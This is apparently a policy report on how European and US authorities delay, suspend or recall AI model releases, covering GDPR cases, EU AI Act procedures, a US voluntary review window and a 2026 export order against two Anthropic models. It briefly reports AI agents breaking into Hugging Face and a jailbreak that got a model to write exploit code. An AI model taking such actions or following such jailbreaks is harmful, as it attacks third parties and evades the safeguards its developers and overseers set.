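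A German consumer organisation, Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen, asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop Meta's AI training. The court refused on 23 May 2025. It found, after the quick review allowed in emergency cases, that Meta could rely on legitimate interest, and noted that this matched the assessment by Ireland's Data Protection Commission. Hamburg's data protection authority had begun its own urgency procedure but dropped it a few days later because it preferred a common European approach. Meta started training on 27 May.

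The pause lasted 11 months and covered the whole EU, whereas an Article 66 measure would have lapsed after three months and covered one country. Meta could have resumed at any time, at the risk of a formal order, so part of the delay was its own choice. Still, an informal request with no time limit can evidently delay a company for longer than the formal power can.

The DPC had to go further with X, which was training its chatbot Grok on Europeans' public posts. X began using the posts on 7 May 2024 but only began offering users a way to opt out in July. In August, the DPC applied to Ireland's High Court for an order under section 134 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which allows the court to suspend, restrict or prohibit data processing when there is an urgent need to protect people. The DPC told the court that X had refused to stop. On 8 August, before the court ruled, X agreed to suspend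 its use of posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August. It made that commitment permanent on 4 September, and the DPC ended the case.

After 27 days, a lasting restriction on one batch of data replaced the suspension. Grok remained available throughout, and the settlement did not require X to withdraw or redesign it. The DPC later opened two inquiries, neither of which suspended the chatbot. The first, opened in April 2025, concerned whether the training was lawful. The second, opened in February 2026, concerned sexualised images of real people, including children, that users had made with Grok.

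A national authority can more easily issue a formal order when a company has no lead authority. OpenAI had no EU establishment, and therefore no lead authority, in March 2023, when the Italian authority ordered it to stop processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country and restored it about four weeks later with clearer notices, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training.

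### Fifteen months to write a draft

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2518* (2025) is meant to speed up cross-border cases. It came into force on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement*, but its rules apply only from 2 April 2027, and most of them only to investigations that begin after that date. Any inquiry into an AI launch in 2026 therefore still follows the old deadlines.

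| Step | GDPR alone | With the 2025 regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Lead authority summarizes the key issues | Not required | 3 months |
| Lead authority circulates a draft | "Without delay" | 15 months from the start, plus up to 12 in complex cases |
| Other authorities object | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Lead authority revises the draft or refers the dispute | No fixed limit | 3 months |
| Board checks the objections | No separate period | 4 weeks |
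| Company responds to new points | No separate period | Up to 2 weeks |
| Board decides | Up to 2 months and 2 weeks | Unchanged |
| Lead authority issues the final decision | 1 month | 1 month |

A complex case with only one draft would take almost three years if every period were used in full, a little longer than the WhatsApp case took. Without the 12-month extension, it would take about two years. In simpler cases, the draft is due within 12 months.

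A late draft or final decision is still valid, so a lead authority that misses a deadline can still act, and the company does not win by default. A person whose complaint is stuck can point to the missed deadline in court. Other authorities have a stronger remedy if the lead authority extends the 15-month deadline and then misses the extended one. Any of them that has warned that people need protection can then impose a provisional measure in its own country without having to prove urgency.

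The regulation also makes late objections harder. The other authorities can comment on the key issues early in the investigation. If they stay silent or agree on its scope, they normally cannot dispute the scope after the draft arrives, unless the lead authority ignored what they had agreed or new facts reveal a significant risk. This should prevent some disputes, but an understaffed authority could lose part of its right to object more than a year before it sees a draft.

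### Slow, but stricter

Critics say the system is slow and gives the lead authority too much control. The WhatsApp case supports both complaints. The other authorities could not object until there was a draft, and the DPC took two years to write one. In July 2021 the DPC had at least 28 privacy investigations open into technology companies, ten of them into Facebook, according to BNN Bloomberg. A single overloaded office can therefore slow enforcement for the whole EU. McCann FitzGerald also points to differences between national procedures, so the delays are not all Ireland's fault.

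Defenders can cite the same case, in which eight authorities objected and the DPC ended up imposing a heavier penalty, for more infringements, than it had proposed. A lead authority that expects objections also has a reason to write a tougher draft, an effect that would not show up in a count of formal disputes. The objections added about nine months, which seems reasonable given that the draft had already taken 24. However, a larger fine does not prove better privacy, and the General Court could still annul the Board's decision.

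For AI launches, the complaint about the lead authority is more serious. Objections can correct a lenient penalty later, but 33 months is about 20 times as long as a leading model typically keeps its lead. In the Bard, Meta and Grok cases, the DPC got results within weeks because it intervened early, which it could do without the other authorities' votes. The same cases suggest that the others can do little once the DPC is satisfied. Hamburg's authority had the legal power to seek a three-month halt to Meta's training in Germany but gave up the attempt. The EU AI Act has its own procedure for objections between market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police product safety, and they too will have to decide how often to oppose each other's decisions.

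## Alerts and objections under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 contains two procedures for challenging an AI product. One covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and is run by the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The other starts with a national market surveillance authority and covers AI systems, the products that companies build on models, such as chatbots or tools that rank job applicants.

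In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus. The amending law, *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026), left the articles on both procedures (79 to 81 and 90 to 93) unchanged but altered their reach. It postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for systems in certain regulated products. It also gave the AI Office sole charge of many systems that national authorities might otherwise have supervised.

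### Thirty-one votes for an alert

A scientific panel of independent experts advises the AI Office. The Commission appointed 60 members to two-year terms on 1 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence.

Under Article 90, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or belongs in the Act's category of models with systemic risk. This category is for the most capable models, and the Act presumes that a model belongs in it if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The panel does not have to prove that a model is dangerous or that its developer broke the law.

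The voting rule is harder to satisfy. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a simple majority of the panel's members for an alert, or 31 of the 60, however many take part. An absence therefore normally has the same effect as a vote against. The panel's rules of procedure can provide for a silence procedure, in which a proposal passes unless members object by a deadline. Using it for alerts would make the majority much easier to reach.

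The alert must give reasons. According to ai-act-law.eu, it must also name a contact at the developer, describe the relevant facts and include anything else the panel considers relevant.

Finding those facts may be the panel's main difficulty. To get documents from a developer, the member leading the work must first get the support of a third of the panel (20 members) and then ask the AI Office to request them. The AI Office can refuse if it considers the request unnecessary or disproportionate. The panel can also hold public hearings and gather information itself, but the Commission pays members only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so members who draft an alert on their own initiative are apparently unpaid.

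The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to use its powers or close the matter. It can ask the panel for more information before deciding, and the alert does not count as complete until the panel supplies it. The AI Office therefore has some control over when its deadline starts, as agencies do in merger review. The panel has no right of appeal if the AI Office closes the alert.

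The alert is a challenge right, but the AI Office, rather than the developer, has to respond to it. The developer can release its model while the panel votes and the AI Office decides, and can keep selling it afterwards unless the Commission takes a further step.

### From a question to a recall

The Commission has several powers to choose from after an alert. It can also use them without one.

| Step | Threshold | Time limit |
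|---|---|---|
| Qualified alert (Article 90) | "Reason to suspect" a risk or that a model belongs in the systemic-risk category, plus 31 votes | AI Office decides within two weeks |
| Request for information (Article 91) | The information is necessary to assess compliance | Commission sets a deadline for the developer |
| Evaluation of the model (Article 92) | Earlier answers are insufficient, or the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk | Commission sets a deadline for access, but none for finishing |
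| Order to reduce a risk (Article 93) | The evaluation raised "serious and substantiated concern" | None |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | "Necessary and appropriate" | None |

Under Article 91, the Commission can ask for the documents the Act already requires a developer to keep, and for any other information it needs to check compliance. Before it evaluates a model, the AI Office must consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, on which the member states sit. An alert about a dangerous model is the Act's main example of a reason to investigate systemic risk, so the panel's opinion probably has the most influence at this stage.

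*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the European Commission, when evaluating a model, to demand access to its source code, its weights and the servers that run it, including every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the testers do. If it hires outside experts, it must take into account any contracts they had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. It can appoint members of the scientific panel as experts without a separate selection procedure.

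The AI Office may choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before it requests information, access or a change to the model. If the dialogue is about a change to a systemic-risk model, the developer can offer its own measures to reduce the risk, and the Commission can make that offer binding and end the case. Before the Commission imposes a measure, the developer normally has at least ten working days to comment, except in urgent cases.

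The last two thresholds in the table do not match the severity of the measures. The Commission needs an evaluation that raises concern before it can order a developer to reduce a systemic risk, but Article 93 does not expressly require an evaluation before a recall, which is much harsher. A court would probably make a recall harder to order than the text suggests, because EU measures must be proportionate and the Commission would struggle to justify a recall where better safeguards would be enough. Still, a developer cannot assume that the Commission will evaluate the model or try milder measures before ordering a recall.

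A restriction under Article 93 lasts until the Commission lifts it or the Court of Justice annuls it, so a procedure triggered by a suspicion can result in something close to a veto.

### An emergency stop with no end date

The 2026 regulation, which entered into force on 10 August 2026, added a faster route. The Commission can order interim measures against a developer before opening proceedings that could lead to a fine. These measures include "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The Commission must show that the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It must also make a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to a breach.

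Interim measures are the closest thing the Commission has to a suspensive right over models, but the regulation sets neither a maximum length for them nor a deadline for the Commission's final decision. If the Commission does nothing more, the model presumably stays blocked, like a clinical trial on hold, even without a final finding that the developer broke the law.

However, the developer might have a good argument in court. The AI Act itself does not mention interim measures against general-purpose models. The Commission created this power in a regulation that is supposed to set out the details of evaluations and proceedings, and the developer could argue that a new power to block a model goes beyond that. No court appears to have considered the question.

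The scientific panel can put its evidence in an alert, but it cannot order interim measures and must rely on the Commission to agree that the matter is urgent.

### What developers file at launch

The Commission has a right to notice, so its AI Office should normally know that a powerful model is coming. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. The usual test is training compute, so notice is often due well before the launch.

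The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, adds more detailed reporting. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

That chapter calls for two documents. The first is a framework that describes how the developer assesses and limits systemic risks in general. A developer must finalize its framework at least two weeks before releasing a model and give it to the AI Office within five business days of finalizing it. The AI Office could therefore have as little as a week to read a new framework before the launch. The framework does not contain the new model's test results, and a developer that already has a framework can keep using it for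 later models.

The second document, the Model Report, describes a particular model's capabilities, the risks the developer found, the safeguards and the reasons for releasing the model. The developer must give the report to the AI Office by the time the model reaches the market, so it can arrive on launch day. It can arrive up to 15 business days later if the AI Office has already received a shorter interim report and believes the developer is acting in good faith.

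None of this creates a waiting period. The AI Office does not have to approve either document, and the launch can go ahead without a response. An objection would not stop the launch unless the Commission used its powers under the Act. The Omnibus made the Code's modest status even clearer by removing the Commission's power to approve it through a formal legal act and by describing such codes in its recitals as having "limited legal effect".

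Suppose a developer sends its full report three weeks after launch, the AI Office shares it with the scientific panel the same day, and the panel immediately votes for an alert. If the AI Office then takes its full two weeks, it decides whether to start asking questions five weeks after the model's public release. By Epoch AI's count, a rival beats the median leading model about two weeks after that.

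### Questions first in 2026

The Commission could begin enforcing the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Full enforcement for models on the market before August 2025 does not begin until August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

In July, AI agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized technology companies, complained to Soares that Europe had been silent about the attack. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups that had urged the Commission to use its new powers, said that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years".

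The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in August, in two sets. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to the 24th and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to the 29th, though the dates may refer to different letters. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor their models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published a proper summary of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office. The Commission also asked these companies how they were complying with copyright law.

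The companies probably had to answer the August requests, which Mondaq describes as legally binding, because the requests concerned models and Article 91 obliges a model provider to supply what the Commission asks for. A provider that fails to do so risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. There is some doubt because the AI Office titled its letter "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Under the Omnibus, a company that receives a "simple request" about an AI *system* may decline to answer, although it can be fined for a misleading reply.

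Asked about OpenAI's agents on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He also called the Act "fully enforced", which was an overstatement, since the requirements for high-risk systems were still more than a year away. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission was building secure test environments to examine models itself and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this.

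As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have announced a qualified alert, an evaluation or an order against a model. Starting with questions makes sense, because the AI Office can test a model for compliance only after it finds the developer's answers insufficient. But it can test a model for systemic risk without waiting for answers, and an AI agent breaking into another company is a plausible reason to do so. Politics might also make the Commission cautious. After it fined Google €890 million under a different digital law in July, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price".

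### How a national ban spreads

The procedure for AI systems gives national authorities more direct power. An authority must evaluate a system if it has sufficient reason to think the system threatens people's health, safety or fundamental rights. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority orders the company to fix, withdraw or recall it within no more than 15 working days. If the company does not do enough, the authority must take provisional measures in its own country, such as a ban, and notify the Commission and the other member states.

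The others then have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a practice the Act prohibits, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 81*. If neither another authority nor the Commission objects in time, the measure counts as justified, and the other countries must restrict the system too. If there is an objection, the Commission must decide the dispute within six months of the original notification, or within 60 days for a prohibited practice.

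Suppose that in January 2028 a Danish company starts selling a tool that ranks job applicants and runs on another developer's model. The Dutch authority finds that the tool gives lower scores to women who have taken maternity leave. On 18 February it tells the company that it plans to order a correction, and the company has ten working days to respond. On 6 March it issues the order, which gives the company until 27 March to fix the tool. The company changes very little. On 28 March the Dutch authority bans the tool in the Netherlands and notifies the other countries.

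If nobody objects by 28 June, every other member state must take appropriate restrictive measures without undue delay, so the company loses its other EU markets too. If the Danish authority objects on 20 June, say because it thinks the Dutch tests used unrealistic applications, the Commission must consult both sides and the company, and decide by 28 September. If it finds the ban justified, the other countries must also take restrictive measures. Otherwise, the Netherlands must lift the ban.

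The objection does not suspend the Dutch ban. It protects sales in the other 26 countries for up to three more months, but the company can be out of the Dutch market for six months even if the Commission decides in its favour. The Act does not say what happens if the Commission is late, so presumably the Dutch ban would continue and the rest of the EU would remain open.

An urgent national measure under the GDPR lapses by default after three months, whereas a national ban under the AI Act extends to every member state if nobody objects within three months. An understaffed authority that never reads the Dutch file has in effect agreed to restrict the tool in its own country. This favours safety if the first authority was careful. If it made a mistake, the company can challenge the measure in court, but otherwise depends on somebody else noticing the mistake within three months.

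The example is set in 2028 because the requirements for hiring tools do not apply until 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities have a separate 2030 deadline. According to a recital reproduced by Springlex (2024), the procedure applies to high-risk systems that present a risk, to prohibited systems, and to systems that break the transparency rules and present a risk. Until the postponed requirements start, national authorities can therefore use it mainly against the last two groups. The prohibited group grew on 2 December 2026, when a ban took effect on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

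A company can try to avoid the high-risk rules by classifying its own product as lower risk. Under Article 80, a national authority that doubts this classification can check it and order the company to comply. If the company does not, the authority can take the same provisional measures, and the same objection periods apply.

### Chatbots beyond the reach of national authorities

The Dutch authority could not have used this procedure against ChatGPT. Since the Omnibus, the AI Office alone supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model or belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer. It also supervises AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. Exceptions include critical infrastructure and systems in certain regulated products, but a frontier developer's own chatbot will usually fall under the AI Office.

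National authorities have lost the right to suspend these products, but they can still ask the AI Office to investigate. An authority needs "well-founded and sufficient reasons" to suspect an infringement, and it must describe the facts and the rules it thinks the company broke. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request and say within four months whether it will act, with reasons if it will not. The product stays on sale during that time unless the AI Office intervenes.

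If the AI Office plans to restrict, withdraw or recall one of these systems, it must first tell the authority in each country where the decision would apply. Putting the AI Office in sole charge makes it less likely that one country will ban a chatbot by mistake and that the ban will then spread by default. But it also means that no national authority can use the AI Act to take a chatbot off its own market if the AI Office is slow or reluctant to act.

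## The 30-day government review window in the United States

The US government has only a voluntary arrangement that gives it no power to stop a release, whereas the European Commission can order a model off the market. Yet within a month of announcing the arrangement, the White House had persuaded OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6.

President Trump announced the arrangement on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order instructs federal agencies but places no obligations on developers.

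### What the order offers

Section 3 gave the agencies 60 days to write a classified benchmark that measures how capable AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, consults other officials and decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered. It can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners", and work with the government to choose those partners.

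The trigger covers only models that are strong at cyber operations, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon does not qualify on that basis alone. It is also hard for developers to predict whether a model will be covered, because the test is classified and they cannot run it themselves. By contrast, they can estimate whether a model has passed the EU's training-compute threshold.

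The order expressly does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so an agency cannot cite it as authority to block a launch. It also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a developer cannot use it to sue an agency that takes longer than 30 days. On paper, the government has a right to notice only if the developer agrees.

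### Why day 30 may not be launch day

The 30-day window ends with the release to trusted partners, and the order sets no limit on the time between that release and the public one. Suppose a developer gives the government access on 1 September and plans to give the model to a group of banks and utilities on 1 October. Under the order, the public launch could follow on 2 October or in December.

The gap gives defenders with early access time to fix some software flaws before attackers get the same model. The order directs agencies to help defenders such as "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities" get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also sets up a clearinghouse through which the government and companies coordinate to find software flaws and distribute patches.

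A full 30-day review followed by two weeks of partner-only access would take 44 days, nearly all of a typical seven-week lead. But the review may delay the launch by only a few days, or not at all, if the government examines the model while the developer is still running its own tests.

### From 90 days to 30

The government was already testing some models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had announced agreements in early May to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Later that month, more than 60 of Trump's political allies, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, urged him to vet AI models before release. But even officials who favoured testing had backed away from government approval of models, according to Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026).

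A May draft of the order gave the government up to 90 days for review. Some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a note by the lobbying firm BGR. Trump was due to sign the draft in late May, and the White House had invited leading AI executives to the ceremony (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). He postponed the signing at the last minute. The tech industry had raised concerns, and Trump told the press that he disliked "certain aspects" of the text, according to heise's *Trump halts key regulation for AI models*.

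He signed a very similar order less than two weeks later. BGR found two notable differences in the section on frontier models. The limit had fallen to 30 days, and the agencies also had to consult the Secretary of Commerce.

The new 30-day limit is much closer to the 14 days the industry wanted than to the draft's 90. But this is only a partial win for the industry, because the wait between release to trusted partners and release to the public still has no limit.

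### Which releases had to wait

The staggered release of GPT-5.6 is the clearest case. In late June, before the framework existed, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the model's release. GMX's *White House tells OpenAI to limit release of newest model* cites CNN's reporting that the White House considered GPT-5.6 comparable in capability to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The restricted stage lasted two weeks, according to AI policy consultant Michelle De Mooy (De Mooy (2026), *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*).

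Altman reportedly told his staff that the government was approving customers, but accounts differ. In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was dictating who could use the latest models. A White House official replied that it does not provide approvals for AI releases from private companies (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026)). Both statements could be narrowly true if officials chose the first customers without formally approving the launch.

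Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 is a less clear case. In September, Anthropic offered it only to a set of US organizations and wrote that it was coordinating with the government to give more partners access as soon as possible. It gave no date, according to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek report based on Politico's reporting. Anthropic had limited an earlier Mythos model to selected partners before the order existed, so it might have restricted this one anyway.

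The 19-day suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June came from a binding export order, not from the voluntary window.

In August, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) went much further, claiming in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The claim appears in the executive summary, which names no releases. "Unspecified criteria" is fair, but "regularly preventing" is hard to support from the best-documented cases at the time, since OpenAI did release GPT-5.6 and the export order applied to models that were already out. There may have been other delays that neither the government nor the developers disclosed.

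### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, a White House official told Semafor. They then briefed companies that had not seen the details before, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that a company that missed the briefing might have to decide whether to opt in without knowing the terms. The White House had still not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News.

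Part of the framework leaked to Axios, and The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) describes what Axios found. Developers place a model in a secure environment for the 30-day review, during which even their own employees have limited use of it. The framework reportedly covers only closed models, although open models are the ones nobody can recall after release. This exemption matters less while the best open models trail the closed ones by about four months, but within that time an open model could reach the level at which the government wanted to review a closed one.

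Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act to see the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to hand over key documents (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). A coalition of groups from the left and right also wants the framework published. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that secrecy favours the large companies that have read the framework, since the preview largely left out open-source developers.

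De Mooy proposes publishing the threshold but keeping the tests secret, as the government has done with encryption. For decades, US export rules set how long an encryption key could be, in bits, before controls applied. A company could work out its obligations from the key length, while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified. The AI equivalent would be a public list of the cyber abilities that trigger a review.

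### The case for a voluntary and confidential process

The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) says the administration wants to defend government systems and critical infrastructure without losing America's lead in AI. A voluntary process suits both aims. The agencies built this one in two months, far faster than Congress usually passes a law, and they can presumably change it just as quickly when models improve. Small developers need no licence, and large ones can give the government's hackers access to a model before criminals can use it.

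There are also good reasons for confidentiality. Developers are handing over valuable unreleased models, and the order requires the government to protect their intellectual property and guard against insider threats. Keeping the tests secret also makes it harder for developers to train models to pass them. A Semafor columnist argued in *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* that the review mainly gives the government a head start on cyber attack and defence, which it would want to keep private. He added that there isn't much of a safety standard to hide, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe.

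These are good arguments for hiding the test questions and the flaws that the tests reveal, but much weaker reasons to hide which kinds of models the framework covers or how long a developer may have to wait. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* accepts the need for some secrecy but sees no justification for withholding the definition of a covered model. According to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), the proposed vetting system had some in the industry wishing for Biden-style regulation by late June, which suggests that they too would have preferred more formal rules.

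### Britain waits its turn

In September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) until the US government had tested them. AISI tests leading models before release, also on a voluntary basis. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg (Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*).

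Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes a senior US official as saying that the government wanted to secure American systems first and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". The quote is some evidence that government reviews had become routine, though a routine review need not delay a launch.

The request had limits in practice. Anthropic did not give AISI Mythos 5.1, but AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, as the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee. On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request. Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately responded to Reuters' questions about it, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

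While the request stood, it could delay a second review by AISI without delaying the launch. If AISI had to wait for a 30-day US review to end, it would get a model no earlier than the trusted partners did. By the time AISI found a dangerous flaw, dozens of companies might already be using the model.

### A small testing centre without a permanent director

The Commerce Department has its own testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which until recently was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The June order does not mention the centre. The NSA decides which models are covered, and the Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through the head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the centre's parent body.

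CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. In April, the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The centre stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

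In November, two former officials told AP that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry the White House could alter or suppress the centre's findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The centre has continued to do some work. In October, the company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark for judging the risks of AI models in chemistry, through a partnership with the centre (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026)).

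An understaffed testing centre will miss some dangers, but it won't delay any launches if developers keep to their planned dates. If they wait for the government to signal that it is satisfied, the shortage of staff delays every model in the queue.

### Could a developer refuse?

Lee (2026) and Conner (2026) both call the arrangement a de facto licensing system in their full titles. Lee published *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* in late June, while GPT-5.6 was waiting. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal website Lawfare, Conner noted that it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who had access to it.

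The description fits what reportedly happened to GPT-5.6 much better than it fits the order.

| | The order's text | The GPT-5.6 release |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The developer volunteers a covered model | The White House asked |
| What the government must show | Nothing | Nothing, as far as is publicly known |
| Clock | Up to 30 days before partners get access, no limit afterwards | About two weeks of restricted access |
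| Default on silence | The developer may release the model | New customers reportedly waited for approval |
| Appeal | None | None known |

A developer that refuses a review breaks no rule in the order and faces no fine under it, but it risks the government's reaction. De Mooy thinks companies have probably decided that resisting would be worse for them than complying. They had a recent example in the export order against Fable 5, which came ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that a White House official described the export order as a last resort after "begging them for hours to work with us".

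Merging companies accept extra delay for a similar reason, but an antitrust agency has to convince a judge before it can stop a merger. With an export order, the government can restrict a model first, and the developer has to go to court to challenge the restriction. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the June order "voluntary in form" in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*. Heath (2026) criticizes the order in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* for relying on broad executive discretion instead of ordinary rulemaking.

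The government does not have to show that a model is dangerous, or even that its safeguards are weak. That is tolerable for a short hold but would be much harder to defend after three months. In the earlier invented example, a partial release costs $1 million a day, or $14 million over two weeks. It would be worth that if the review had just a 7% chance of finding and fixing a serious fault, provided the partners themselves caused little harm.

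The delay to GPT-5.6's general release lasted less than a third of the time that a leading model usually keeps its lead, and some customers could use the model throughout. This was a short suspension rather than a de facto veto. A longer delay is possible because, once trusted partners have a model, the developer decides when to release it to everyone else. A developer that fears an export order may not launch until the White House is satisfied.

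## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

On Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received the export order that now affects the voluntary review window. The order suspended two models that the company had launched three days earlier and was already selling. It stayed in force for 18 days.

### Three days on sale

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers that block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work.

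The US government had helped test Fable 5 before the launch. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), US officials, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards. None found a "universal" jailbreak, which is a way around the safeguards that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities. A person close to Anthropic told Karen Freifeld of Reuters that the government had also approved the release.

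Researchers at Amazon, which sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service, then found a narrower jailbreak. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it on Thursday 11 June, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Fortune (2026) adds that Jassy was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, not only Anthropic's. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

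Accounts of Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. White House adviser David Sacks wrote the next day that Amodei had "refused" to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model (Reuters' *Amazon likely voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown*). Anthropic says it had received only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak.

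At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. By midnight Anthropic had switched both off for everyone, according to the R Street Institute, a think tank.

Anthropic's engineers and government officials then met almost daily. On 26 June, Lutnick let the company restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after it went offline.

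### How an export rule reached a chatbot

American export law covers technology as well as goods. Under its "deemed export" rule, revealing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as sending it to that person's home country. A Canadian engineer in San Francisco may therefore need a licence to see her employer's designs, unless she is a permanent resident.

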